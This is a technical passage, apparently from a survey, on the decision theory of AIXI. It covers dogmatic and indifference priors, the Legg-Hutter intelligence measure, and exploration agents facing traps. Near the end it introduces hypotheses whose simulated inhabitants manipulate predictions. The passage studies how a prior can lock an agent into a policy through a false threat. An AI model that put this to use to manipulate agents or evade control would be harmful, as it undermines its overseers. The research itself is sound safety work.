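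*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) raises this dependence on description and three other objections to excluding improbable states. The agent no longer distinguishes between a small risk and a much smaller one, or between a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same excluded probability. It also behaves strangely in unrelated choices, because it won't accept any bet on a state it has excluded. In the Left/Right example, it would pay nothing for insurance against the punishing program, and it would sell that insurance for a penny, promising to pay out $2^{64}$.

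A more careful method, tail discounting, ranks outcomes from worst to best and cuts off a fixed amount of probability at each end. Dividing a disaster into 100,000 versions then makes no difference, because together the versions still have the same probability at the bad end. The 40-bit threat is well within the discarded part, so the agent goes Right.

But this method doesn't escape the trilemma. Suppose the dying man ignores payoffs with a probability below one in a million and otherwise maximises his expected years of life. He accepts the devil's first 13,808 trades, which replace a certain year with a chance just above one in a million of a far longer life. He then refuses the next trade, although it offers ten times as many years and lowers the probability by only another 0.1%. He accepts very unlikely gambles until he reaches the threshold, then suddenly becomes timid.

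Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting small probabilities, including tail discounting, either leads to fanatical choices itself or gives the agent circular preferences, so that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The same two problems arise if the threshold varies with the context.

### Programs that stop producing output

Some programs can threaten an action without specifying a penalty. Suppose a program copies p until the agent first goes Right, and then never produces another symbol. In the 40-bit example, 10 of the extra bits specified N. This program doesn't need them, so it has only about 30 extra bits and roughly a thousand times the weight.

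How much this matters depends on the value that the agent gives to a missing future. Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of missing output. If it means death, the agent gets nothing more, as in AIXI's standard value formula. If it means ignorance, the agent uses the lowest expected utility across all ways of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations. The Choquet integral, a formula from the theory of imprecise probability, gives exactly this value.

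They prove that the two answers agree if the possible rewards are a finite set of non-negative numbers that includes 0. In that case the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which is also what the agent gets if it dies. One can therefore read AIXI's usual formula as a cautious response to ignorance, without assuming anything about death.

The answers differ when 0 isn't a possible reward. In the perilous environment described earlier, action 1 safely pays 1, while action 2 pays 2 but half the time ends the interaction first. Counting the ending as death made action 2 the worse choice, worth 2/3 against 1. But the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so under ignorance the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step. Always taking action 2 is then worth

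$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2^{-t}\Bigl(2\cdot 2^{-t}+1\cdot(1-2^{-t})\Bigr)=\frac43$$

and the agent prefers action 2.

Negative rewards make the difference much larger. An agent that treats missing output as death values it at 0, which is better than any negative reward. Alexander and Hutter compare this to a slot machine, which a player should keep playing if it always pays between 0 and 1 dollars but walk away from if it always pays between −1 and 0. So if the agent's usual rewards are negative, a program that stops producing output after the agent goes Right gives it a reason to go Right. An agent that assumes the worst instead treats the missing rewards as the lowest possible.

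Wyeth and Hutter also mention a third treatment, Solomonoff normalisation, which roughly drops any hypothesis that makes no prediction and rescales the others. The table applies all three to a program that has 30 extra bits and stops when the agent goes Right.

| Treatment of missing output | Value of Right if totals lie between 0 and 1 | Value of Right if totals can be as low as $-2^{64}$ |
|---|---|---|
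| Death | just under 1 | just under 1 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | just under 1 | about −17 billion |
| Drop the program and rescale | 1 | 1 |

Assuming the worst has a technical advantage. If an algorithm can approximate a non-negative, continuous utility from below, then an algorithm can also approximate the worst-case value from below. The standard value under the death interpretation generally can't be approximated this way when rewards can be negative.

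Wyeth and Hutter don't think this settles which treatment is right. They know of no strong argument that missing output tends to coincide with a chance of death, but they also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism. They suggest looking for a philosophically justified way to redistribute the missing probability, though no standard one seems to exist. Until there is one, a designer who allows very negative rewards and also assumes the worst gives every program that stops the largest penalty available, and the program needs no extra bits to specify that penalty.

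## Check how much the choice of universal machine decides

If rewards stay between 0 and 1, a threat that takes 40 extra bits lowers the value of an action by less than a trillionth. But the figure of 40 is for a machine on which a program has to spell out its switch and its trigger. On another universal machine the same threat may need no extra bits, and then its posterior weight can be close to 1. In that case, neither bounding the rewards nor ignoring small probabilities helps, because the probability of the threat is no longer small.

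For any computable policy, even a bad one, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy for as long as AIXI expects it to earn at least slightly more than nothing.

### The dogmatic prior

The construction starts with an ordinary universal mixture ξ, the chosen policy π and a small positive number ε. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that works as follows:

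- While the agent takes the actions that π would take, ν produces observations and rewards with the same probabilities as ξ.
- From the first departure onwards, ν gives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell.

This punishing program copies the whole mixture instead of a single model p. A program that copies p fails as soon as an observation contradicts p, but ν's predictions change with the data exactly as ξ's do, so nothing the agent sees while following π can count against ν more than against ξ.

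The new prior mixes the two:

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

ξ′ is still universal. Every environment in ξ keeps at least a fraction ε/2 of its old weight, so all the weights are positive. They add up to less than 1, which the definition allows. A program can approximate ν from below because it can do so for ξ. Some universal machine therefore has ξ′ as its random-bits prior, by the converse that Wood and colleagues proved.

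Now suppose the agent has followed π throughout a history h. Both ν and ξ gave h the same probability, so their weights are still in the ratio 1/2 to ε/2. After rescaling, the posterior weight of ν is

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+\varepsilon/2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}$$

and it never moves while the agent follows π.

If the agent continues to follow π, both parts of the mixture predict the same rewards, so the value is $V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)$, the same as under the old mixture. If the agent departs, the ν part is worth 0 and the ξ part is worth at most 1. The value of departing is therefore at most

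$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 0+\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\cdot 1=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}<\varepsilon$$

So whenever π's value under the old mixture exceeds ε, the action π recommends is the only optimal one. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ the dogmatic prior because the threat of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology.

For example, suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The left one always pays 0.02 and the right one always pays 1. Let π be "always play left", and let ε be 0.01. The environment ν then has a weight of about 0.99, so playing right is worth at most 0.0099, even if all the remaining weight is on environments where the right machine pays 1. Playing left is worth about 0.02 once the agent has some experience of it. If the agent's estimate for the left machine never falls to 0.01 before then, the agent plays left forever and gives up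 98% of the reward it could have had.

### A machine that threatens by default

A universal machine U′ with this property is easy to describe in terms of an ordinary machine U. U′ reads the first seven bits of every program. If all seven are 1, it runs the rest as U would. Otherwise it runs the rest inside a guard, which passes on the output while the agent follows π and replaces all output with zeros after the agent departs from π.

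If we fill the input tape with coin flips, 127 out of 128 programs run inside the guard. The guarded programs together behave exactly like ν, and the unguarded ones behave like ξ. While the agent follows π, the guarded programs have a weight of 127/128, and departing from π is worth at most 1/128.

The threatening version of p had about a trillionth of p's weight on U, but it has 127 times p's weight on U′. U′ is still a universal machine, and an ordinary program needs only seven 1s in front of it to run there.

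### Seven bits in prediction and in action

Those seven bits hardly matter for a predictor that only watches. Every program for U also works on U′ with seven more bits, so the limit on the number of mistakes, which is K(α) for a computable sequence α, rises by at most seven. If the shortest description of α on U is 10,000 bits long, the limit rises from 10,000 to at most 10,007.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that the priors of any two universal machines agree to within constant factors on every string. Algorithmic information theory therefore treats the choice of machine as largely insignificant and proves only theorems that hold for every machine. The paper applies the same standard to its own theory, counting as predictions only what stays the same when the machine changes. Very little of what AIXI does would pass this test, because a change of machine can make it follow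 almost any computable policy.

A predictor sees the right answer after every mistake, so a constant factor can mislead it only a limited number of times. But the dogmatic agent is wrong only about an action it never takes, so a limit on wrong predictions doesn't limit how much reward it loses by avoiding that action.

In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent predicts a sequence of bits and gets a reward of 1 for each correct answer. If the policy π predicts every third bit correctly, an agent with a prior dogmatic about π gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than guessing at random. This happens, for example, when the sequence is 110110110… and π is "always answer 0". After a while the agent can predict almost perfectly that its rewards will repeat the pattern 0, 0, 1. It therefore knows when the next bit will be 1, but still answers 0 because it thinks any other answer would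 probably lose it every later reward.

The constant is harmless for prediction only if it is small. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that the error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large for any particular sequence, so arbitrarily bad decisions don't contradict Solomonoff's optimality theorems. If the interpreter takes a million bits instead of seven, the theorem allows a million extra mistakes.

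### The indifference prior

Another choice of machine makes AIXI indifferent between all its options. This works when the agent has a finite lifetime of m steps, meaning that it gives no weight to rewards after step m.

Suppose there are two actions, Left and Right. Leike and Hutter build a universal machine on which every program starts with an m-bit key. If the k-th bit of the key is 1, the machine swaps Left and Right at step k before passing the action to the rest of the program. Otherwise it passes the action unchanged.

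All keys have the same length, so all have the same weight. Whatever actions the agent picks, the sequence that reaches the rest of the program is equally likely to be any of the $2^m$ possible ones. The agent can't work out the key from experience, because each bit affects only one step and the earlier bits don't help predict the later ones. Its actions therefore make no difference to the probabilities of the first $m$ observations and rewards. All policies have the same value, so all are optimal, and what AIXI does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

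Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural. Its shortest program is longer than m bits, and a designer has to know the agent's lifetime to build it. If the agent lives longer than the key, the result no longer holds. Prediction has a similar weakness on such a machine, because the bound of K(α) mistakes allows a predictor to get all of the first m symbols wrong.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

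These priors also undermine a well-known attempt to measure intelligence. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy is the value it achieves in each computable environment, weighted by the universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w_\nu V^{\pi}_\nu=V^{\pi}_\xi$$

Here ν runs over all the environments in the mixture, and the values are taken before any data. Scores lie strictly between 0 and 1 because the mixture includes one environment that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives a reward of 0.

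AIXI has the highest possible score, since it maximises this same sum, but only if AIXI and the measure use the same universal machine. Hutter calls a policy with the highest score balanced Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter show what can happen if the machines differ.

The argument relies on discounting. With discount factors of $2^{-t}$, two policies that agree for the first ten steps have scores within 0.001 of each other on any machine. So a computable policy can come very close to any achievable score using only a table of what to do in the first few steps.

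The worst possible agent minimises its expected reward. Storing its first ten steps in such a table gives a computable policy π with nearly the lowest possible score. There are only finitely many histories of up to ten steps, and π has positive value after each of them, so we can choose an ε below all these values. With the resulting dogmatic prior, AIXI follows π for ten steps. Its score on the original machine is therefore also close to the minimum, even though it maximises expected reward under a universal prior.

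We can also keep AIXI the same and change the measure. Suppose that AIXI's first action, on its own machine, would be Left, and take an environment where going Left first gives 0 forever and going Right first gives 1 forever. This environment resembles the buddy environments that make every policy Pareto optimal. Those could have a negligible weight, but a new universal mixture can give this one a weight of 0.999. AIXI then scores less than 0.001, every policy that starts by going Right scores more than 0.999, and no deterministic policy scores in between.

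For any computable policy, there is also a universal machine on which it scores within ε of the maximum. Leike and Hutter's example is the policy "do nothing". On a machine that is dogmatic about doing nothing, AIXI does nothing for the first several steps, and no agent can outscore AIXI on that machine.

If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy, computable or not, there is a universal prior that makes it the only optimal policy until the agent's life ends. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine, though they think it may still serve as a gold standard.

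### Can we rule out such machines?

No definition of a natural universal machine is generally accepted, which weakens the objection that nobody would choose a machine with a threat built into it. Leike and Hutter agree that the dogmatic and indifference machines should count as unnatural, and they suggest using them to test any proposed definition.

A proposal that goes back to Hutter's 2005 book requires a short interpreter for the new machine on some reference machine. One could also require a short interpreter for the reference machine on the new one. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of both interpreters for their two constructions. Here U is the reference machine, K(U) is the length of U's shortest program for itself, and c is a constant.

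| Machine | Bits needed to run U on it | Bits needed to run it on U |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | m | K(U) + K(m) + c |
| Dogmatic, policy π | −log₂ ε, rounded up | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + c |

The requirement works fairly well against the indifference prior, because the interpreter for U takes a million bits for an agent that lives for a million steps. But the dogmatic prior takes only seven bits at ε = 0.01. (The proof's mixture gives ξ a weight of ε/2, which would take eight bits, but the machine with the guard shows that seven are enough.) If the designer wants the agent to follow π even when it expects to earn only a millionth of the maximum, 20 bits suffice.

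In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe π, so limiting its length would exclude machines that are dogmatic about complicated policies. But a policy such as "always go Left" takes very few bits, and a limit tight enough to exclude a machine that is dogmatic about it would probably exclude many harmless ones. The requirement also leaves the main question open, because somebody still has to choose the reference machine.

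Markus Müller looked for a way to avoid that choice in 2010. As Leike and Hutter describe it, his method gives each universal machine a probability of simulating each other machine, with shorter interpreters making simulation more likely. He then looked for a stationary distribution, a set of weights on the machines that stays the same when every machine passes on its weight according to these probabilities. Such a distribution would have measured how natural each machine is without favouring any at the start, but none exists.

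*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* offers a partial answer. If some class of universal machines has desirable properties for induction, it can't allow arbitrary weights on machines or mixtures. The dogmatic prior depends on such arbitrary weights, because Leike and Hutter assign half of the total weight to an environment of their choice. Excluding arbitrary weights still doesn't determine which machine a designer should use.

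An arbitrary policy may be safe from accidental threats. The weights on a machine sum to at most 1, so at most one policy can have a hell environment with more than half the weight, and at most 100 can have one with a weight of 0.01 or more. If π is one of a great many policies that could have been singled out, a machine that nobody built with π in mind is therefore unlikely to be dogmatic about it.

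This is less reassuring for very simple policies. Imagine a programming language in which a program stops if it receives an action for which it has no instructions. Suppose the agent has always gone Left, and a complete model of its world needs 20 bits to describe what happens when it goes Right. A program that leaves out those bits fits the history just as well and is 20 bits shorter, so it has about a million times the weight of the complete model. If the agent goes Right, this program produces no more output, and AIXI's standard value formula counts the missing rewards as zero. The agent has a strong reason to keep going Left, although nobody wrote a threat into the language. This example is made up, and in a real language it may well be simpler to handle both actions with the same instructions. But it suggests that a machine can be dogmatic without looking malicious.

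### When the dogmatic prior fails

The agent can abandon π if it expects π to earn very little. In the slot-machine example with ε = 0.01, suppose the left machine pays only 0.005. If the rest of the mixture assigns high probability to the right machine paying 1, playing right has an expected reward of about 0.0099, so the agent tries it and receives 1. Because ν assigned that reward zero probability, its weight immediately falls from 0.99 to 0.

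A value below ε doesn't guarantee that the agent will abandon the policy. If the rest of the mixture assigns the right machine an expected value of only 0.3, playing right is worth about 0.003, so the agent stays with its current choice, which is worth 0.005. The dogmatic prior therefore works best for policies that are mediocre but not terrible, and a designer can make it work for worse ones by choosing a smaller ε.

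Another exception is an agent that looks only one step ahead. Hutter proved that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with this horizon, and Leike and Hutter comment that no threat of hell can deter such an agent. In the sequence 110110110…, the agent soon becomes almost certain that the next bit is 1. Answering 0 would then earn almost nothing on that step, and the agent doesn't care about later steps, so the threat of later punishment doesn't stop it from answering 1. Looking only one step ahead doesn't help in the slot-machine example, because hell begins on the same step where the agent departs, so the agent still prefers a near-certain 0.02 to an expected 0.0099.

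Leike and Hutter also mention that the Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally in ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the current observation contains everything relevant to what happens next. The process is ergodic if the agent can expect to get from any state to any other in a finite time, whatever policy it follows. If the prior includes only ergodic Markov decision processes, no hypothesis can predict that a choice leads to a permanent hell.

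The agent must also become more patient without limit. With discount factors of $2^{-t}$, it never looks much further than ten steps ahead, so a punishment that lasts a thousand steps deters it as much as a permanent one. With factors of $1/t^2$, about half of the remaining weight at step t lies more than t steps ahead. By step 1,000,000, a thousand bad steps therefore carry little weight compared with the possible gain from finding something better. Hutter proved that, under these conditions, the agent's value approaches the best possible value.

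Ordinary Markov decision processes don't give the same protection. If they can contain traps, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI in any loop that gives it some expected reward. More generally, any Bayesian agent is vulnerable if its environments respond to its actions and its designer can give those environments any prior weights. The protection in the ergodic case depends on assuming that every mistake is recoverable, which an agent in an unknown world can't know.

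### How recent work presents AIXI

Some recent papers still describe AIXI in terms that predate these results. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which extends the theory to quantum information, introduces the classical agent as universally optimal, and as Pareto-optimal and self-optimising in Hutter's sense. Neither of the last two properties distinguishes AIXI from other policies in the class of all computable environments. Every policy is Pareto optimal in that class. A policy is self-optimising if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of a class, and Leike and Hutter point out that no policy can do this for all computable environments. For example, if going Left first leads to hell in one environment and going Right first leads to hell in another, any policy will do badly in at least one of them.

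*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), which Hutter co-authored, lists the same two properties but adds the caveat. It calls AIXI a theoretical gold standard and recalls a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment. It explains that this is false in general because a bad universal prior, notably the dogmatic prior, can prevent it. A footnote adds that one can choose the universal machine so that the Solomonoff prior is itself dogmatic, so the problem is not limited to priors that depart from the $2^{-K(\nu)}$ formula. The paper suggests adding exploration to AIXI to alleviate the problem.

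Genewein and colleagues present the Legg-Hutter score as a formal definition of machine intelligence, with AIXI as its upper bound only when the score uses AIXI's own prior. They mention the objection that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for building useful systems in ours. If the choice of universal machine matters in practice, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training an approximate universal predictor on it.

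This would replace a choice of machine with a choice of data, which is probably easier to make sensibly. A single record of a departure from π that didn't lead to hell would refute a dogmatic environment. But the data would have to include such a departure, and the agent would have to treat what happened to someone else as evidence about what would happen to it. If everyone in the records went Left, even a billion records would leave the weight of ν at 0.99.

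## Choose how much the agent should explore

If nobody in the records ever played the right-hand slot machine, somebody has to play it to refute the dogmatic environment ν. AIXI won't, because the Bayes-optimal amount of exploration is zero. The left machine pays 0.02, and AIXI estimates that the right one is worth at most 0.0099, including everything it could gain from finding out the truth.

A designer can make the agent explore more by having it try actions that look bad. Trying them refutes false threats, but it also leads the agent into real traps.

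### AIXI stops exploring on every universal machine

An agent is asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if, in each of them, the value of its policy approaches the best value available from its current position. In papers from 2010 and 2013, Laurent Orseau showed that AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. His theorem holds for every prior that gives all these environments positive weight, while the dogmatic prior requires a specially built machine.

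The proof, which Leike reproduces, starts with an environment where choosing Left gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. Choosing Right sends the agent down a corridor that gives no reward and leads back to the start. The corridor gets longer over time, so that a trip begun at step t uses up all but 1/t of the discount weight remaining at that step. With discount factors of $2^{-t}$, the corridor is 10 steps long around step 1,000 and 20 steps long around step 1,000,000.

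Suppose AIXI went Right infinitely often. Each time, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t. On-policy convergence means AIXI's estimate of that value would also have to approach 0 at these steps. But the true environment is deterministic, so its posterior weight never falls below its prior weight w, and AIXI must always value going Left at w/2 or more. Once its estimate for going Right is below w/2, going Right contradicts the assumption that AIXI maximises expected reward. So there is some step $t_0$ after which it never goes Right.

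A second environment is identical until $t_0$, but after that Right gives a reward of 1 at every step. AIXI has seen the same history, so it keeps going Left and gets 0.5 per step when it could get 1. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, in which the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worthwhile.

Leike notes that a Bayesian agent such as AIXI learns to act well if it is given the history of another policy that explores enough. An agent could therefore explore until some step and then switch to the policy that looks best. This is guaranteed to work only if the agent's estimates are close to the truth when it switches, and it can't check that without knowing the true environment.

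A 2025 result by Meulemans and colleagues has a similar limit. They prove that their Bayesian agents, which also predict their own actions, converge to policies that are nearly best responses to the agents' beliefs. An agent that plays the left machine forever because it believes in hell also fits that description.

### Strong, weak and in-mean optimality

Let $d_t$ be the difference between the best available value at step t and the value of the agent's policy. There are three common ways to require that this difference disappears.

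| Standard | Requirement | Large mistakes it allows forever |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | With probability 1, $d_t$ tends to 0 | None |
| In mean | The expected value of $d_t$ tends to 0 | Ones whose probability at step t tends to 0 |
| Weak | With probability 1, the average of $d_1,\ldots,d_t$ tends to 0 | Ones that take up a vanishing share of the time |

Strong optimality implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. For example, suppose an agent knows that one slot machine pays 1 and another pays 0, but plays the bad machine on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In its first million steps it does this only 20 times, so its average loss tends to 0, as weak optimality requires. But with discount factors of $2^{-t}$, it loses at least half of its value each time it does this, so it meets neither of the other standards.

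All three standards require the agent to keep exploring forever, because the environment might change after it stops. Exploring for one step at a time may not be enough, since a large reward might lie at the end of a long path. Leike shows that the agent has to explore infinitely many times, each time for an entire effective horizon, the stretch of future steps that contains nearly all of its remaining discount weight.

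Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) explain in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that picking actions partly at random gives an agent an advantage. The agent can let its probability of exploring approach 0 and still explore infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability 1/t at step t.

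That simple rule works for the slot machines. If the agent starts at step 2 and plays the right machine with probability 1/t, it has a 1/1,000 chance of not having played it by step 1,000. But suppose Right leads somewhere good only on steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores on those steps with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so it has about a 29% chance of never going Right on any of them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that schedules that reduce exploration more slowly have the same weakness when the events are even rarer.

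### Four ways to make the agent test a threat

To compare the more careful methods, suppose ν has weight 0.99 and the true environment, where the right machine pays 1, has the remaining 0.01. Playing the left machine never changes these weights.

**BayesExp**, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, alternates between exploring and following AIXI's policy. It measures how much it expects to learn by its expected information gain, which is roughly how far its posterior weights are likely to move. (An agent that looked for surprising observations instead might spend its time watching random noise.) At each step, BayesExp

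1. calculates the largest information gain it can expect within an effective horizon;
2. explores for that whole horizon, in the way that maximises information gain, if the result is above a threshold;
3. otherwise takes one step of AIXI's policy.

The threshold falls towards 0 over time. One play of the right machine would reveal which environment is true, but this gives only about 0.081 bits of information on average, because the agent is already fairly sure of the answer. If the threshold at step t is $1/\sqrt t$, it falls below 0.081 at step 154. BayesExp then explores for four steps and plays the right machine at least once, since no other action would give it any information. It receives 1, the weight of ν falls to 0, and it plays the right machine from then on.

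BayesExp is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than time. If the horizon grew in proportion to time, each burst of exploration would take up a fixed share of the time elapsed so far, and the average loss might not tend to 0.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends **Thompson sampling**, a method from 1933, to general environments. The agent draws an environment at random according to the posterior weights, follows the best policy for it for an effective horizon, and then draws again. In the example, the agent draws ν 99% of the time and plays left, and draws the true environment 1% of the time and plays right. It therefore takes 100 draws on average to refute the threat.

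The guarantee is optimality in mean, and it needs no condition on how the horizon grows. Leike and colleagues also show that Thompson sampling isn't strongly optimal. Their counterexample contains infinitely many hypotheses of the form "from step k onwards, two exploratory actions in a row lead to a better reward". Even if all of these are false, the agent draws one of them infinitely often. After the first exploratory action it should turn back, but it is already committed to the second. With a discount factor of 1/2, it loses at least 1/8 of the maximum value every time. Leike and colleagues leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal, although Cohen, Catt and Hutter describe it that way in both of their papers.

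**Inq**, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, comes from the 2019 paper by Cohen and colleagues. It considers expeditions of every length m, each of which is a plan for learning as much as possible in m steps. At every step, it might start an expedition or take the next action of one that would have begun up to m − 1 steps earlier. The probability of each of these choices is

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\ \eta\times\text{expected information gain}\right\}$$

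where η is a constant that the designer chooses. The first term keeps the total probability of exploring at or below 1. The second makes exploration rarer as the agent runs out of things to learn. In the example, with η = 1, one-step expeditions alone give Inq about an 8% chance of playing the right machine at every step, so it takes about 12 steps at most on average.

Inq is strongly optimal in all computable environments if its effective horizon stays bounded, as it does with discount factors of $2^{-t}$. Nobody knew before whether any policy could achieve this. The proof uses a simplicity prior slightly steeper than $2^{-K(\nu)}$ so that the agent's total expected information gain is finite. Inq's probability of exploring therefore tends to 0, and by the time it is close to 0, Inq can predict the results of any plan of a given length.

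An agent that uses **optimism** ignores the weights and acts on the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the history. Peter Sunehag and Hutter studied this approach in several papers from 2012 onwards. The right-hand machine gives a reward of 1 in the true environment, and no machine gives more than 0.02 under ν, so the optimistic agent chooses the right-hand machine on its first step. According to the 2020 paper by Cohen and colleagues, optimism gives weak optimality in a restricted set of environments.

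An optimistic agent needs some restriction on its class of programs. After any history, some program reproduces everything so far and then gives a reward of 1 forever, whatever the agent does. If the class contains all such programs, every action looks perfect to the agent, and it can't use the data to choose one.

The table shows how long each agent takes to test the right machine, including when the designer changes ν's prior weight to 0.999999.

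| Agent | Guarantee | First test if ν has weight 0.99 | First test if ν has weight 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesExp | Weak | Step 154 | About step 2.2 billion |
| Thompson sampling | In mean | About 100 draws | About 1 million draws |
| Inq | Strong | At most about 12 steps on average | At most about 47,000 steps on average |
| Optimism | Weak, in restricted classes | Step 1 | Step 1 |

The guarantees for the first three agents hold in both columns because they concern only behavior in the limit. Leike remarks that an agent can be arbitrarily lazy for any finite number of steps and still be asymptotically optimal. A designer who controls the prior can therefore make these agents obey a false threat for as long as they run.

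In some classes, the mixture ξ is itself one of the hypotheses. A prior can then put nearly all its weight on ξ, so Thompson sampling mostly does what AIXI would do.

Exploration can also lose a lot of reward when there are no traps. Leike and colleagues describe a row of slot machines in which the first is known to pay slightly less than 1, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay 0. Suppose the first machine pays 0.99 and there are 1,000 others. Over 1,000 plays, AIXI stays with the first machine and earns about 10 less than it would have by always playing the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 500 machines on average while looking for the best one, and earns about 500 less.

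### When the threat is true

If ν is the true environment, every agent in the table eventually plays the right machine and gets 0 forever. Both environments predict the same results for the left machine, so the agent can't learn from playing it whether the threat is real.

Whether the test is worth the risk depends on how much the agent has to lose. If the left machine gives a reward of 0.02 and the right machine would give 1, the test raises expected reward if the probability of hell is below 98%. If the left machine gives 0.9, the probability must be below 10%. An agent that already does well should therefore require much better evidence of safety. An agent that maximizes expected reward already accounts for this, but the probabilities it uses still come from the prior.

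No method of exploration can avoid this problem in every environment. Suppose, as before, that going Left first leads to hell in one environment and going Right first leads to hell in another, and that the other choice gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Even an agent that tosses a coin then loses, on average, half of the available reward in each environment.

Asymptotic optimality doesn't count such a loss, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. Once the agent is in hell, the best available value is 0, so the agent is performing optimally. To meet this standard, the agent has to look inside every trap it can reach, since any of them might contain a large reward. Leike credits Toby Ord with the formulation that either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal.

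Cohen and colleagues prove a formal version of this. They assume the agent can't find a way to get nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that did could safely stop exploring. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either make the event happen or reach a point where it becomes inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation where following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability.

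The agent has to try every such plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that the event hasn't happened after 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%, and it approaches 0 as the attempts continue. When the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ordinary power before it could no longer harm itself. They add that the result applies to every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time, even without the assumption about maximum rewards.

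An agent with an ordinary prior may have excellent evidence that walking off a cliff is fatal, but some computable environment still has treasure at the bottom for anyone who jumps after today. A strongly optimal agent must eventually test that hypothesis, which is a much worse problem than having to test a few implausible threats.

#### If every mistake is recoverable

The results are much better when the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike calls an environment recoverable if, as time goes on, an agent that has followed even the worst policy can switch to the best one and expect almost the same future value as if it had followed the best policy from the start. Under mild conditions on discounting, an agent that is optimal in mean, such as one using Thompson sampling, then loses a vanishing amount of reward per step compared with the best policy.

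Discount factors of $2^{-t}$ make recoverability a very strong assumption. The agent's horizon never grows, so the assumption holds only in environments where the agent can recover faster and faster. With factors of $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the horizon grows, and the agent has more time to recover as it gets older. At step 10,000, 99% of the remaining discount weight lies within about the next 940 steps, and at step 1,000,000 it lies within about the next 9,200.

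Researchers who study exploration often assume that every mistake is recoverable. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is more dangerous than most simplifications. An algorithm that wrongly assumes its errors follow a bell curve often does only slightly worse in practice, but one that wrongly rules out unrecoverable mistakes may fail catastrophically because it doesn't account for them.

### Leave the test to a mentor

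As an alternative, they propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee either takes the action that looks best or defers to the mentor, and it is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice. In the limit, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring tends to 0. In a simple test environment with traps and a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

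With the slot machines, the outcome depends on what the mentor knows. A mentor who knows that the right-hand machine is safe will play it, and one reward of 1 then refutes ν. Because the mentor acts in the agent's place, the reward becomes part of the agent's own history, and the agent doesn't have to decide whether someone else's experience applies to it. But if the right-hand machine leads to hell and the mentor plays it by mistake, the agent is trapped too. And if the mentor always plays the left-hand machine, Mentee can do the same forever and still satisfy its guarantee, since it earns as much as the mentor.

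In 2020, Michael Cohen and Hutter also proposed combining a mentor with pessimism, the opposite of Sunehag and Hutter's approach. A pessimistic agent judges each action by the worst result predicted by any hypothesis it takes seriously. If ν is one of those hypotheses, the agent avoids the right machine and relies on the mentor to test it, whether ν has a weight of 0.99 or 0.01.

A pessimistic agent gives way to many threats that AIXI would ignore. With rewards between 0 and 1, a threat with 40 extra bits barely changes AIXI's estimate of an action, but a pessimist that includes the threat among its hypotheses judges the action as if the punishment were certain. To prevent this, the designer has to exclude hypotheses below some probability, which brings back the problems of ignoring small probabilities.

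The mentor can't refute every threat either. If the environment can tell who chose an action, a program can punish the right machine only when the agent chooses it. Suppose this condition adds ten bits to ν, giving the new program about a thousandth of ν's weight. When the mentor plays right and receives 1, this rules out ν and raises the new program's probability to about 9%. An agent that maximises expected reward now values the right machine at about 0.91 and plays it. A pessimist that takes a 9% probability seriously still refuses, even after the mentor has played the right machine a million times.

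## Look for programs whose inhabitants manipulate the prediction

Almost every threat so far has needed extra bits because someone had to write a trigger into the program. In a 2016 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an adversarial hypothesis that doesn't need those bits. Its program runs a whole universe in which intelligent beings evolve and work out for themselves which prediction to change and when, so no trigger or penalty has to be written in.

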